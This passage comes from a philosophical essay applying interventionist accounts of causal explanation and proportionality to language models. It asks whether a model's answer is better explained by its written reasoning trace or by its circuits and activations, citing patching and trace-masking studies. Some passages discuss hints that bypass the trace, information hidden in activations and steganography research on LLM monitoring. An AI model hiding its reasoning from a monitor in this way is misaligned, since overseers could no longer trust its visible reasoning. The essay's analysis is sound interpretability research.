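A complete list of a network's weights and activations seems to have none of these limits. With enough computation, one can use it to predict the network's output on easy and hard problems, for any prompt, and under any ablation. If wider invariance makes an explanation deeper, the complete list would seem to be a deeper explanation than any that cites a written step or a circuit.

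Woodward responds to a general form of this objection from Brad Weslake and other philosophers. They argue that fundamental physics can in principle answer every what-if question that economics or psychology can, as well as questions about when their generalisations break down. Under interventionism, physics would then always provide the better explanation, even of the stock market.

Woodward replies that an explanation has to show what the behaviour depends on, not merely imply it. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes electrons, but in the 1950s he said he did not understand why superconductivity occurs. The behaviour may have followed from his theory, but nobody had yet shown what it depended on. Woodward adds that the objection would rule out too much. If physics would also predict better than economics under ideal conditions, the same reasoning would stop us from using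 predictive success to choose between economic theories.

The point about displaying dependence is weaker for language models, because anyone with a model's weights can change the prompt and compute the new answer, whereas nobody can calculate stock prices from particle physics. But each run shows the result of only one change. Even after running the model on a thousand cities, we would still have to notice that the answer changes only when the new city is in a different state.

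Woodward also argues that finer details may make no difference once we fix the coarser variables, a relation he calls conditional irrelevance. Given a gas's temperature and volume, for example, the exact positions of its molecules almost never affect its pressure. The coarser explanation is then no worse than the detailed one, though Woodward does not claim it is better. If the details still matter, he thinks we should include them, even if the explanation then mixes levels.

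This is a better reply to the objection, but it depends on facts about each model. Gemma usually reaches the right answer on GSM8K even after a written step is corrupted, so that step alone does not determine the answer. Something else in the prompt or the network must also affect the answer, and an explanation that cites only the written step omits it.

The most detailed explanation doesn't always hold under the widest range of changes. Retraining may change nearly every weight, and a calculation with the old weights would then give the wrong activations. If the retrained model still goes from Dallas to Texas to "Austin", the coarser explanation still holds even though the detailed one fails. If we treat the weights as variables too, the transformer's equations hold both before and after retraining. But they also hold for models that answer "Houston", so they explain "Austin" only when we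 also supply the new weights.

This argument concerns changes to a single model. Woodward distinguishes whether a causal relation is invariant from whether it applies to many different systems. If an unrelated model also went from Dallas to Texas to "Austin", that would not make the explanation of this model's answer any deeper.

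## How specific the cited cause should be

The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to bring the effect about and no more. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets is shown a scarlet one, and it pecks. The target's being red seems a better explanation than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at other shades of red too.

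In the Dallas case, we could likewise say that the model answered "Austin" because the prompt named Dallas, or because it named a city in Texas. The first explanation is too specific, as "scarlet" was, since the model would have given the same answer if the prompt had named Houston.

Both claims about the pigeon meet M*, the minimal condition for causation, because changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop the pecking. Woodward therefore counts both as true, but thinks they differ in how much they explain. A causal claim can state a dependence that doesn't exist, or it can leave out one that does. "The scarlet colour caused the pecking" leaves out that a crimson target would have had the same effect. Woodward doesn't use proportionality to test whether a causal claim is true, partly because a claim can leave out more or less but can't be more or less true.

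McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends the view that only proportional causes are genuine causes. Critics object that this would make many ordinary claims false. For example, we say Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but he would also have died if he had eaten it, so drinking it seems too specific to count as the cause. McDonald replies that we normally take the only alternative to be that he took no hemlock at all. This saves the ordinary claim, but its truth then depends on which alternatives the speaker has in mind. When explaining models, it seems simpler to accept that many causal claims are true and compare how informative each one is.

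### A variable with only two colours

Woodward proposed a version of the requirement in 2010, labelled (P). It describes an ideal that a causal claim can approach more or less closely. The claim should

- (a) convey accurately when the effect would take each of its alternative states, and
- (b) convey nothing else, so that every change in the state of the cause goes with a change in the effect.

In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) explains how (P) favours "red". Let SCARLET be a variable with the values scarlet and not scarlet. An explanation on which the pigeon pecks only when SCARLET is scarlet fails (a), because the pigeon would also peck at crimson. An explanation that uses a variable with a separate value for every shade, and a rule for which shades lead to pecking, is accurate but fails (b), because changing scarlet to crimson makes no difference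 to the pecking. RED, with the values red and not red, meets both conditions.

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's "Variables Problem"*, Franklin-Hall (2014) identifies a narrow variable that also meets both conditions and has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect. But an explanation using this variable doesn't show whether the pigeon would peck at any other colour.

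Franklin-Hall argues that we can always construct a variable whose two values are the exact state of affairs that led to the effect and some equally exact state that would have prevented it. Suppose a car crashes on a bend at 50 mph and would have crashed at any speed above 30. A variable with the values 50 mph and 20 mph meets (P) just as well as one that records whether the speed was above 30.

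An obvious fix is to require that a variable's values cover all the possibilities, which is called exhaustivity. McDonald thinks that interventionists already assume this, and that the context determines which possibilities count. The scarlet-or-cyan variable is therefore suitable if the pigeon's targets come from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, but not if a target could be any colour.

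This seems right, and it also applies to experiments on models. Researchers who compare only two prompts are in the same position as that factory's customers. If they patch activations only between the Dallas and Oakland prompts, they can show that the answer depends on which of these two cities the prompt names, but not whether another city in Texas would have worked as well as Dallas.

Woodward later replaced (P) with a comparative condition, (P*), which applies when several causal claims about the same effect use different variables and all meet M*. Under (P*), we should prefer the claims that more fully show what the effect depends on, other things being equal. The scarlet-or-cyan variable is worse than RED by this standard, because from RED we can also work out what the pigeon would do if the target were crimson or green.

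We have to specify the effect before applying (P*), because a variable can capture everything one effect depends on but miss much of what another depends on.

### Listing every possible cause

Franklin-Hall argues that exhaustivity leads to explanations that are far too general. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. We could define a variable that is true if the target is red or any of these other things happens, and false otherwise. This variable covers more of the ways to make the pigeon peck than RED does, so exhaustivity seems to favour it.

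Most effects could have come about in several ways. A vase might break because someone hits it with a bat or blows it up with dynamite. We would therefore have to explain nearly every event by citing a long list of possible causes, most of which did not occur. Franklin-Hall says such an explanation suffers from "explanatory hypoxia", because it is so abstract that it gives almost no information about what happened.

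Woodward replies that the list merges variables we should keep separate. A variable cannot have two values at once. A cannonball, for example, cannot have a mass of both 10 kg and 20 kg. But colour and tickling are distinct variables, because a target can be red while someone is tickling the pigeon, and an experimenter can change either without changing the other.

Keeping colour and tickling as separate variables lets us answer more what-if questions. If someone blindfolds the pigeon, the target's colour no longer affects whether it pecks, but tickling still makes it peck. We can represent this by removing the link from colour to pecking and keeping the link from tickling. The merged variable has only one link to pecking, so we can't remove the effect of colour alone. (P*) therefore favours the separate variables.

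This reply shows what is wrong with the merged variable, but it doesn't show that RED is better than an explanation that mentions food, tickling and stimulation separately. Woodward thinks the longer explanation is better if we want to know what makes the pigeon peck in general. If we want to explain one peck that only the red target caused, the other possible causes are arguably irrelevant.

Blanchard defends RED as an explanation of a single peck. On the interventionist view, an explanation should identify changes that would have altered the outcome. RED identifies every such change that the scarlet-or-cyan variable does, because making the target cyan is one way of making it not red. RED also identifies others, such as making the target green.

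The merged variable does not improve on RED in the same way. Citing it shows that the pigeon would not have pecked if the target had not been red and nobody had fed, tickled or stimulated it. It does not show that changing the colour alone would have prevented the pecking, because someone might also have been tickling the pigeon. We can therefore prefer RED to the scarlet-or-cyan variable without having to prefer the merged variable to RED.

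Blanchard concludes that exhaustivity should apply only to alternatives, which are circumstances that rule each other out. A target can't be both crimson and scarlet all over, so a good explanation of the peck should cover crimson too. It doesn't need to cover tickling, which could happen whatever colour the target is.

This limit stops exhaustivity from favouring the merged variable, but it doesn't make RED better, so Blanchard adds a principle of specificity. Suppose an explanation says an outcome occurred because of A or B, when changing A would have altered the outcome and changing B would not. Citing A alone is then better, because mentioning B wrongly suggests that changing B might have made a difference.

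In Blanchard's example, Suzy breaks a window by throwing a rock at 3.8 metres per second, and any throw faster than 3 metres per second would have broken it. "Because she threw it faster than 3 metres per second" is a better explanation than one that gives the exact speed. Adding "or because a bomb exploded nearby" makes the explanation worse, since there was no bomb and preventing one would not have saved the window.

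*Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, describes a harder case in which the pigeon has learned to peck at both red and yellow targets and is shown a red one. Exhaustivity favours "red or yellow" as the cause of this peck, even with the limit to alternatives, because red and yellow rule each other out. The survey treats this cause as artificially general. The phrase is clumsy, but it seems a good explanation, because this pigeon would also have pecked at a yellow target, and someone told only that it pecked because the target was red would probably expect otherwise.

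Another case in the survey is the claim that the pigeon pecked because the target was red and black holes exist. Black holes exist in every situation we would normally consider, so this combination predicts pecking just as well as the red target alone does. To see that black holes are irrelevant, we have to ask what would happen without them.

The same problem arises in experiments on models, where it is easier to solve. If every prompt in an experiment is in English, "the prompt names a city in Texas and is in English" fits the results as well as "the prompt names a city in Texas". Researchers can test whether the language matters by translating some of the prompts.

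### When two inputs give the same output

Clause (b) of (P) faces a different objection. Sober and Shapiro, in *Against proportionality*, criticise the idea that a statement of a cause should say no more than is necessary to bring about the effect. Woodward discusses their example of a function that gives Y = 6 both when X = 3 and when X = 22. One function that does this is

Y = (X − 3)(X − 22) + 6

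Suppose X is 3 and Y is 6. It seems correct to say that Y is 6 because X is 3, since Y would have been −28 if X had been 5. But clause (b) counts against this explanation, because Y would also have been 6 if X had been 22. Under clause (b), we would instead say that Y is 6 because X is "3 or 22", which doesn't seem any better.

(P*) has no such clause. The function gives the correct value of Y for every value of X, so it leaves nothing out. Woodward accepts that the same reasoning applies to the pigeon. A variable with a separate value for every shade does as well as RED, as long as we also state which shades lead to pecking. That variable makes more distinctions than we need, but the rule linking shades to pecking shows which of them don't matter.

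Blanchard isn't fully convinced that this example should make us stop preferring RED to the finer variable, but does not argue the point. One difference is that "red" is a simple description of a group of similar colours, while "3 or 22" is just a list. If that is why we prefer RED, we prefer it because it is simpler, not because the finer explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, argues that the finer variable can be preferable. A hook can hold a picture of up to 20 pounds. Someone hangs a picture that weighs 32 pounds, and it falls. Let W be the weight in pounds, and let F be 1 if the picture falls and 0 if it doesn't. The explanation is then

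W = 32, and F = g(W), where g(W) is 1 if W is greater than 20 and 0 otherwise.

The value of W specifies what actually happened, and the function g specifies how falling depends on weight. Hitchcock thinks most discussions of proportionality wrongly require a single description of the cause to specify both.

We could replace W with a variable that records only whether the picture weighs more than 20 pounds, but that variable would help explain only what happens with this hook. The exact weight also helps explain how much the picture costs to ship and whether someone can lift it.

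In a reply to Hitchcock, Woodward agrees with much of this. If a person can lift up to 50 pounds, a model that covers both whether the hook holds the picture and whether the person can lift it needs a finer variable than "more than 20 pounds or not". But Woodward maintains that we can leave out finer detail when it makes no difference to the effect we want to explain. If we only want to know why the picture fell, it is enough to say it weighed more than 20 pounds.

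### Measuring proportionality in bits

Several philosophers have used information theory to measure how well a cause fits its effect. The entropy of a variable Y is our average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The information that X gives about Y is the amount by which learning X reduces this uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, compare several measures built from these quantities. They calculate each measure from the results of interventions on X, so a common cause of X and Y doesn't add to the score.

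Suppose there are eight equally likely colours and four are shades of red. The pigeon pecks half the time, so the entropy of pecking is 1 bit. RED removes all of this uncertainty and therefore gives 1 bit of information.

SCARLET gives much less information. One time in eight the target is scarlet, and then we know the pigeon will peck. The other seven times it is one of seven colours, three of them red, which leaves 0.985 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is 7/8 × 0.985 = 0.862 bits, so SCARLET gives only about 0.14 bits.

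The table compares four variables. The last column gives Gebharter and Eronen's proposed measure of proportionality, I(X; Y) / H(X, Y), which ranges from 0 to 1. H(X, Y) is the joint entropy of X and Y.

| Cause variable | Its own entropy | Information about pecking | Uncertainty about the cause once we know the effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SCARLET | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
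| Exact colour | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Scarlet or cyan, with only those two colours shown | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The amount of information a variable carries about pecking is enough to rule out SCARLET, but not to choose between RED and the exact colour. If we show the pigeon only scarlet and cyan targets, it also doesn't reveal that Franklin-Hall's variable is too narrow. If we show all eight colours and give this variable a third value, "some other colour", its information about pecking drops to 0.25 bits and its score to 0.14. The measure gives a narrow variable a lower score only if we include the possibilities that the variable leaves out.

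*Comparing Causes* (Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz, 2017) uses two quantities to identify the most proportional cause. As Gebharter and Eronen describe the proposal, knowing this cause gives as much information as possible about the effect, and knowing the effect leaves as little uncertainty as possible about the cause. The second quantity distinguishes RED from the exact colour, because if the pigeon pecks, we know that the target was red but not which of the four reds it was, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the exact colour.

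These two aims can conflict. The exact colour gives more information about pecking than SCARLET does, but pecking leaves more uncertainty about the exact colour than about SCARLET. We can't rank the two variables without deciding how much each aim matters. Gebharter and Eronen settle the ranking with a single score, which is higher for the exact colour (0.33) than for SCARLET (0.10).

Gebharter and Eronen treat uncertainty about the effect given the cause as counting against clause (a) of (P), and uncertainty about the cause given the effect as counting against clause (b). Since the revised condition (P*) drops (b), their score fits the 2010 condition (P) better. Measuring only the information that the cause gives about the effect would fit (P*) more closely.

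By that measure, a coarse variable can never score higher than a finer one that determines its value. The target's exact colour determines whether it is red, so the exact colour carries at least as much information about pecking as RED does.

These measures also depend on how often each value occurs. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues show in *Measuring causal specificity* that a cause's specificity for its effect is not well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's states. Suppose half the targets are scarlet and the other seven colours are equally common. SCARLET then gives 0.37 bits about pecking instead of 0.14, even though the pigeon behaves as before. Someone could therefore make a narrow cause look better by choosing test cases that favour it.

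### Eight wordings of a prompt

The same calculation works for a language model. Suppose a multiple-choice question has eight equally likely wordings. Four of them name option B, with phrases such as "I think it's B" or "B looks right to me", and the model answers B exactly when the prompt names B.

Citing one of these four wordings as the cause, as opposed to all the others, gives 0.14 bits, as with SCARLET. The causal claim is true because some other wordings would have changed the answer, but it leaves out the three others that would not. "The prompt names B" gives the full bit. The exact wording also gives the full bit if we state which wordings lead to B, but it has 3 bits of entropy.

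How well a single neuron explains the answer depends on its place in the circuit. Suppose four detector neurons each respond to a different one of the four wordings that name B, and the model answers B if any of them is active. To measure the effect of one detector, researchers could switch it on in a random eighth of the runs, which is how often it is normally active, and off in the rest. When it is on, the model always answers B. When it is off, the model answers B for only three of the eight wordings. The detector's state therefore gives about 0.16 bits of information about the answer, little more than citing one wording does.

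A later neuron that passes on the signal from all four detectors could give the full bit. But researchers would have to intervene on that neuron to confirm this, because a neuron active whenever the prompt names B would appear to give 1 bit on ordinary runs even if it had no effect on the answer.

One detector explains little about when the model answers B in general, but it may be the right neuron to cite for a particular answer. If the prompt uses the first wording, switching off the first detector would change the answer, while switching off any of the others would not. Blanchard's principle therefore favours citing the first detector over saying that at least one of the four was active. We can safely group four wordings together as "names B", because they are alternatives and each prompt has only one of them, but the detectors are distinct variables that researchers can switch independently.

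Hints are a more realistic example of distinct variables. A prompt could mention a professor who favours B and also contain the answer in its metadata. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, the professor hint affected the answer partly through the written trace, while the metadata hint mostly bypassed the trace. If we say only that "a hint" caused the answer, we merge two causes whose effects would change differently if someone edited the trace.

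### Explaining an exact probability

The answer in the example has only two values, B or something else. Suppose we instead want to explain the exact probability the model gives to B, and that it differs for each of the eight wordings. The effect now has 3 bits of entropy. The table gives the information in bits, with the proportionality score in brackets.

| Cited cause | Why B rather than another answer? | Why this exact probability? |
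|---|---|---|
| One wording that names B, or any other wording | 0.14 (0.10) | 0.54 (0.18) |
| Whether the prompt names B | 1 (1) | 1 (0.33) |
| The exact wording | 1 (0.33) | 3 (1) |

Whether the prompt names B is still a cause of the probability, but it leaves 2 of the 3 bits unexplained. According to (P*), we should now prefer to cite the exact wording.

Sometimes a variable between these two is enough. Suppose the probability of B is 0.9 for two wordings that name B confidently, 0.7 for two that name it hesitantly, and 0.1 for all the others. The effect then has 1.5 bits of entropy. We can account for all of it by citing whether the prompt names B and, if so, how confidently.

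Explaining an exact probability requires a lot of detail because small differences in probability count as much as large ones when measuring entropy. Gebharter and Eronen give the example of a mental state that causes another with a probability of 0.7 when one brain state realises it, and 0.69 when a different one does. Suppose two equally likely wordings give B these two probabilities. Knowing which wording was used provides 1 bit of information about the exact probability, but less than a ten-thousandth of a bit about which answer the program then picks.

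Gebharter and Eronen expect small differences of this kind to be very common in the brain. They are probably common in language models too, where almost any change to the prompt slightly alters the probabilities. Researchers therefore have to decide how large a difference they want to explain.

The dispute about the MLP in GPT-2 partly reflects a choice about what to explain. The direction that researchers patched there matters much more for explaining the scores for the two names than for explaining which name the model wrote.

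If we want to know why the model answered B rather than something else, (P*) counts against citing just the prompt's exact wording, because that is too narrow. It lets us cite just the fact that the prompt named B. But an explanation that cites the exact wording and also correctly states which wordings lead to B satisfies (P*) equally well. If we still prefer the shorter explanation, we need another reason, such as its simplicity.

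## Choosing between the trace and the circuit

We should check whether a trace and a circuit compete before choosing between them. Franklin-Hall describes a car that crashes on a wet road while its driver is angry. If a dry road would have prevented the crash, and so would a calm driver, then both the wet road and the anger explain it. The wetness and the anger are distinct variables, like the target's colour and the tickling in the pigeon example.

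The car's exact speed and whether it exceeded 30 mph are not distinct variables, because a car can't travel at 50 mph without exceeding 30. They describe the same feature in different amounts of detail, so choosing between them is a choice of level, unlike choosing between an earlier and a later cause, such as the rain and the wet road.

Two explanations can also differ in level because one includes intermediate steps that the other omits. We can say that a car sped up because the driver pressed the pedal, or we can trace the pedal's effect through the parts of the engine. Franklin-Hall notes that the longer explanation always answers more what-if questions, since it also covers what would happen if a part in between stopped working.

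### Links of one chain

In the imagined run where the model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before answering "Austin", the written word "Texas" and the network's Texas features are separate variables. Researchers can leave the word alone and patch in California features, or change the word and keep the Texas features. If the word activates the features and the features then promote "Austin", both are causes of the answer, so a reader who cites the word and a researcher who cites the features are both right.

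*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) followed a chain like this from a stated fact to an answer. The researchers used 120 pairs of AI agent histories that differed in the token stating the fact, and patched Qwen3-8B's activations between them. Patching had the largest effect at that token up to layer 14, at the question's tokens in layers 16 to 22, and at the final token after that. The fact came from the agent's history rather than a reasoning trace, but a transformer processes both in the same way. The late activations carry what the text stated, so explaining the answer by the text is compatible with explaining it by those activations.

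A network's design limits how much computation it can do between written tokens. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) measures the longest path through a computation that avoids human-readable text. In a standard transformer, this length depends on the number of layers. It could be far greater in a design that passes activations as well as tokens from one forward pass to the next, because a long sequence of steps could then bypass the text. The measure depends on the architecture and training method, so it shows how much unwritten reasoning is possible, but not whether a particular written step contributed to the output.

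Even a standard transformer, though, might ignore the sentence and work out the state again from the prompt. "The answer came through the written sentence" and "the answer came straight from the prompt" are rival claims if each means that the other route played no part. This dispute is about the route, not the level of explanation, and experiments can test both claims. People who agree on the route might still disagree about the level, such as whether to cite the sentence's meaning or its exact wording, or whether to include the circuit that reads it.

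Calling the trace "high-level" can be misleading unless we say what this means. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, distinguishes three ideas behind talk of levels: wholes and their parts, independence from finer details, and what we can feasibly calculate or measure. A trace consists of tokens that the network produces in some forward passes and reads in others, so it isn't made of the circuit's parts in the way that a molecule is made of atoms. If the trace is at a higher level, this must be because finer details don't matter or because we can't keep track of them.

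### The argument from faithfulness

For disputes that do concern level, a natural proposal is to choose the most faithful explanation. The argument for it would go as follows:

1. A correct explanation of an answer accurately represents the process that produced it.
2. Causal abstraction measures this accuracy.
3. If one explanation scores higher than another, it represents the process more accurately.
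4. One level of description scores higher than all the others.
5. Therefore, the explanation with the highest score is at the right level.

The first premise is reasonable, and contrived alignment maps already cast doubt on the second and third. Even if we accept all three, the fourth is false. The small network that compares two pairs of shapes shows why. With binary inputs, the simple model with the variables B₁ and B₂ gets a perfect score. So does a complete description of the network, since it correctly predicts the effect of copying any activation. A table that lists the answer to each of the 16 possible inputs also gets a perfect score. Its only variables are the input and the answer, so it only has to match the effect of changing the input.

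*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes both extremes in general terms. Any circuit is an interpretation of itself, and we can also represent any model as a black box with a single step from input to output. There may be many levels in between. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) notes that abstractions compose, so if a simple model is an abstraction of a network, any abstraction of that model is also an abstraction of the network.

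Faithfulness can still rule out explanations at any level if they make false predictions. But it gives no basis for choosing between faithful explanations at different levels, just as it gives none for choosing between rival algorithms that fit equally well at one level.

One response is to measure how much an explanation leaves out. Sun and Toneva define "interpretive compression" as the greatest distance between any two circuits that implement the same interpretation. If we treat a circuit as its own interpretation and allow only one alignment, no other circuit implements it and the compression is zero. If the interpretation is the black box and we allow any alignment, every circuit that gives the right outputs implements it, so the compression is at its maximum. This puts the two extremes at opposite ends of a scale, but it doesn't establish which point is best.

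We could instead prefer the explanation that answers the most what-if questions. This would exclude the table, which doesn't cover changes to the hidden units, but it would favour the complete network over everything else. Preferring the simplest explanation would lead us to choose the table again. We need a way to tell when further detail stops mattering.

### When details stop mattering

Woodward's conditional irrelevance, which we met earlier, provides this. To state it precisely, let E be the outcome, X a coarser variable and Y a finer one. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if

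- some interventions on X change E,
- some interventions on Y change E, and
- once we fix X, no intervention on Y that is consistent with this value of X changes E.

In Woodward's example from chemistry, the forces inside an atomic nucleus matter to how atoms combine, since without them there would be no stable atoms. But once we know the nucleus's mass and charge, further details about those forces make no difference to most chemical behaviour, so chemists can leave those details out when explaining it.

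In the pair-comparing network, switching the first two hidden units between (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves B₁ at 0 and doesn't change the answer. The same holds for the second pair, so B₁ and B₂ explain the answer as well as the complete list of activations does, and conditional irrelevance makes the complete list unnecessary. Changing B₁ inside the network changes the answer even if the input stays the same. The table leaves out this dependence, so it is a worse explanation by (P*).

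This result holds for binary inputs and for the question of why the network answered "match" rather than "mismatch". B₁ and B₂ can't explain the mistakes the network makes when the differences within the pairs are very unequal.

Conditional irrelevance requires more than a coarse state that can take many detailed forms. Woodward stresses that, in the ideal case, all of those forms must lead to the same outcome. Englberger and Dhami reach a similar condition for causal models. In a chain from A to B to C, it is safe to merge values of B if they all have the same effect on C. It is not generally enough that A affects them all in the same way. For example, a hint might lead a model to write many different traces, but we can treat those traces as one cause of the answer only if they all affect it in the same way.

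Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, gives a version of the condition that uses probabilities and allows exceptions. Applied to a trace with meaning m and wording w, it would say that

P(answer | m, w) ≈ P(answer | m)

for the wordings that researchers substitute. Robertson illustrates the exceptions with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. A glider's present position usually tells us where it will be later, whatever the other cells are doing, but a stray piece of debris can destroy it. We can then add "unless debris gets in the way" as a background condition.

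A trace's meaning might likewise determine the answer except when the wording contains an ambiguous pronoun. The exceptions may cluster. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for groups of inputs within which a simple model is fully faithful, which could help show whether a particular prompt is an exception.

### Keeping the meaning and changing the words

This test is complicated to apply to a trace. The network's weights and the exact text of the prompt and trace together fix every activation, apart from small rounding errors. Fixing the exact text therefore trivially makes the activations irrelevant, but we can't infer from this whether a reader who understands the text can explain the answer.

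Researchers can reword the trace while keeping its meaning, or keep the text and patch the activations. The source of a patch matters because conditional irrelevance covers only changes consistent with the coarser variable, which here is the trace's meaning. Activations from a paraphrase meet this condition. If the activations came from a trace that names California, they would not match the original meaning, and a changed answer would show only that the network uses its activations to pass on what it has read.

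The test also assumes that the trace's content affects the answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) checked this by replacing each of 128 traces with five that the model had written for other questions, all of similar length so that the model had about as many tokens in which to compute. The original answer became less likely on average in every model tested, and the researchers concluded that the models were not doing all their reasoning invisibly. Some answers may still have been independent of the trace, and an irrelevant trace could mislead a model that would otherwise have ignored its own.

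*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) removed different parts of traces for mathematical problems and measured how often a model still answered correctly.

| Change to the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| All letters masked and the lines shuffled | 90.6% |
| Only the final answer masked | 73.3% |
| All digits masked | 0.0% |

As long as the numbers are present, the words and their order seem to make almost no difference to whether the model answers correctly. Shuffling goes further than paraphrasing, because a reader would struggle to find any argument in a shuffled list of numbers. The model may be extracting a likely answer from the numbers rather than following the steps. The 18-point drop when only the final answer is missing suggests that the model often just copies it.

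Results differ on other tasks. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) took traces for two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and MedQA, and removed the sentences that explicitly stated the answer. Accuracy did not change significantly. Cutting progressively more from the end of a trace lowered accuracy gradually, so the useful information was spread throughout the reasoning. A claim that the wording doesn't matter may therefore need to specify the task.

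Paraphrases test meaning more closely. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) reports that models answer almost as accurately from a reworded trace as from the original. But *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points out that seeing no difference after rewording is ambiguous, because the rewording may not have removed the feature that mattered.

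Average accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change. About 18% of answers could switch between right and wrong between two runs with accuracies of 91.3% and 90.6%, if the switches nearly cancel out. To show that wording is irrelevant to a particular answer, researchers would have to reword the trace for that answer many times and check that the answer stays the same. They would also have to change the trace's meaning and check that the answer changes.

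This second check guards against what Woodward calls an ambiguous manipulation. Suppose researchers edit a trace to place Dallas in California, and the model answers "Sacramento" with one wording of the edit and "Austin" with another. The state named in the trace is then not precise enough to explain the answer, and we should include whatever feature of the wording makes the difference.

### What the hidden states hold

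Activations can contain more information than the words at the same position. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a system that writes short summaries of its reasoning and then deletes the reasoning they summarise. It keeps the attention keys and values computed for each summary, which can contain information from the deleted text. In one test, the deleted reasoning included a five-digit passcode. The text of the summary was unrelated to the passcode, but a probe recovered the digits from the summary's keys and values with 60–70% accuracy.

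As with any probe, this doesn't show that the model uses the digits. But the system does better when it runs without interruption than methods that restart do, and the researchers attribute this to the extra information in the keys and values. If they are right, someone who reads only the summaries would miss part of what the answer depends on. This gap doesn't arise in an ordinary transformer, where the earlier text remains available.

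Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, looked for unused information in the activations behind ordinary traces. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and recorded each model's activations as it wrote its reasoning. They then prompted the model for the answer alone, and copied the activation from one trace token into the last position of that prompt, at the same layer. They repeated this for every token in the trace and about half the layers.

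Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with a trace and 8.7% without one. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch made it give the right answer, including nearly all those it had got wrong with a trace. The figures for Qwen were 89.2%, 19.8% and 99.7%.

The near-perfect figures partly reflect how many patches the researchers tried. A trace of 150 tokens with patches at 16 layers gives 2,400 attempts. If each independently had a 1 in 500 chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. The average success rate is more informative. In Llama it ranged from 18.2% to 32.7% depending on the layer, well above the 8.7% accuracy without a patch. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same size, only 20.7% still worked, so the content of the activations usually mattered.

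It is less clear that this content was the solution. When a patch led Llama to write out full reasoning, despite the instruction to give only an answer, the answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when Llama gave just an answer. Activations from the first quarter of the trace worked best. Those from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, and those from the numbers in a calculation 13.2%. Many patches may therefore have made the model reason step by step, rather than supplying an answer it had already worked out.

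The experiment also doesn't test conditional irrelevance, because the run that receives the patch contains no trace. It shows that an activation could lead to the right answer in a different context. When the original trace failed, the model gave a wrong answer despite having the information in that activation, so the information doesn't explain that answer. A more direct test would patch the activation into a run that keeps the trace.

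A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), uses the same kind of patching to sort activations by whether they recover the right answer. It includes activations from failed traces, which could be suitable sources for such a test.

### Better, or only no worse?

Even if the wording and the activations are irrelevant once we know what the trace means, philosophers disagree about whether this would make the higher-level explanation better than the detailed one. Brad Weslake argues that higher-level explanations can be better in themselves, even for someone who could work out everything from fundamental physics. As Woodward reports the argument, the ideal gas law would still hold if molecules obeyed Newton's laws instead of quantum mechanics. An explanation using the gas law therefore covers possibilities that the quantum explanation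 doesn't, and for Weslake this greater abstractness makes it better.

Woodward finds this unconvincing. We can also imagine a world in which tiny men push molecules around so that they obey the gas law, but this possibility doesn't deepen our explanation of actual gases. We deepen it by showing that the law depends only on some general features of quantum mechanics, which certain Newtonian models happen to share.

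The same reply works for a language model. "It worked out the state and then named the capital" could describe a person, or a network with an entirely different design. Fitting such different systems doesn't show that it is a good explanation of what this model did. An explanation that covers several models may still be useful. Sun and Toneva scored how similar networks' representations were on the task of choosing between two names. The average score was 0.73 within one family of models and 0.92 within another, but only 0.13 between families. They suggest that researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one in the same family, which would save effort without making the explanation of either model truer.

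Franklin-Hall agrees that people often judge higher-level explanations to be better, but shares the worry that interventionism will always favour the lower level. She concludes that interventionists need stricter rules about which variables an explanation may use.

Woodward claims only that the higher-level explanation is no worse. In support, he cites the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who point out that we can model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. They think it is fortunate that we can leave the quarks out, but they don't argue that the model without quarks would be better if we had both.

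*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives a different argument for higher-level models. It shows that transforming a low-level model that makes wrong predictions about interventions can produce a high-level model that makes correct ones. This is an advantage only over a faulty low-level model. A complete description of a language model's weights doesn't have this fault, because it correctly predicts the effect of every patch.

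If the answer stays the same when we reword the trace and when we patch in activations from a paraphrase, we can explain the answer by citing the content of the trace. A list of activations would also be accurate, but it wouldn't show that this explanation is wrong. It seems sufficient to prefer the trace explanation because it is shorter and easier to use, without claiming that it is deeper.

### Human limits and purposes

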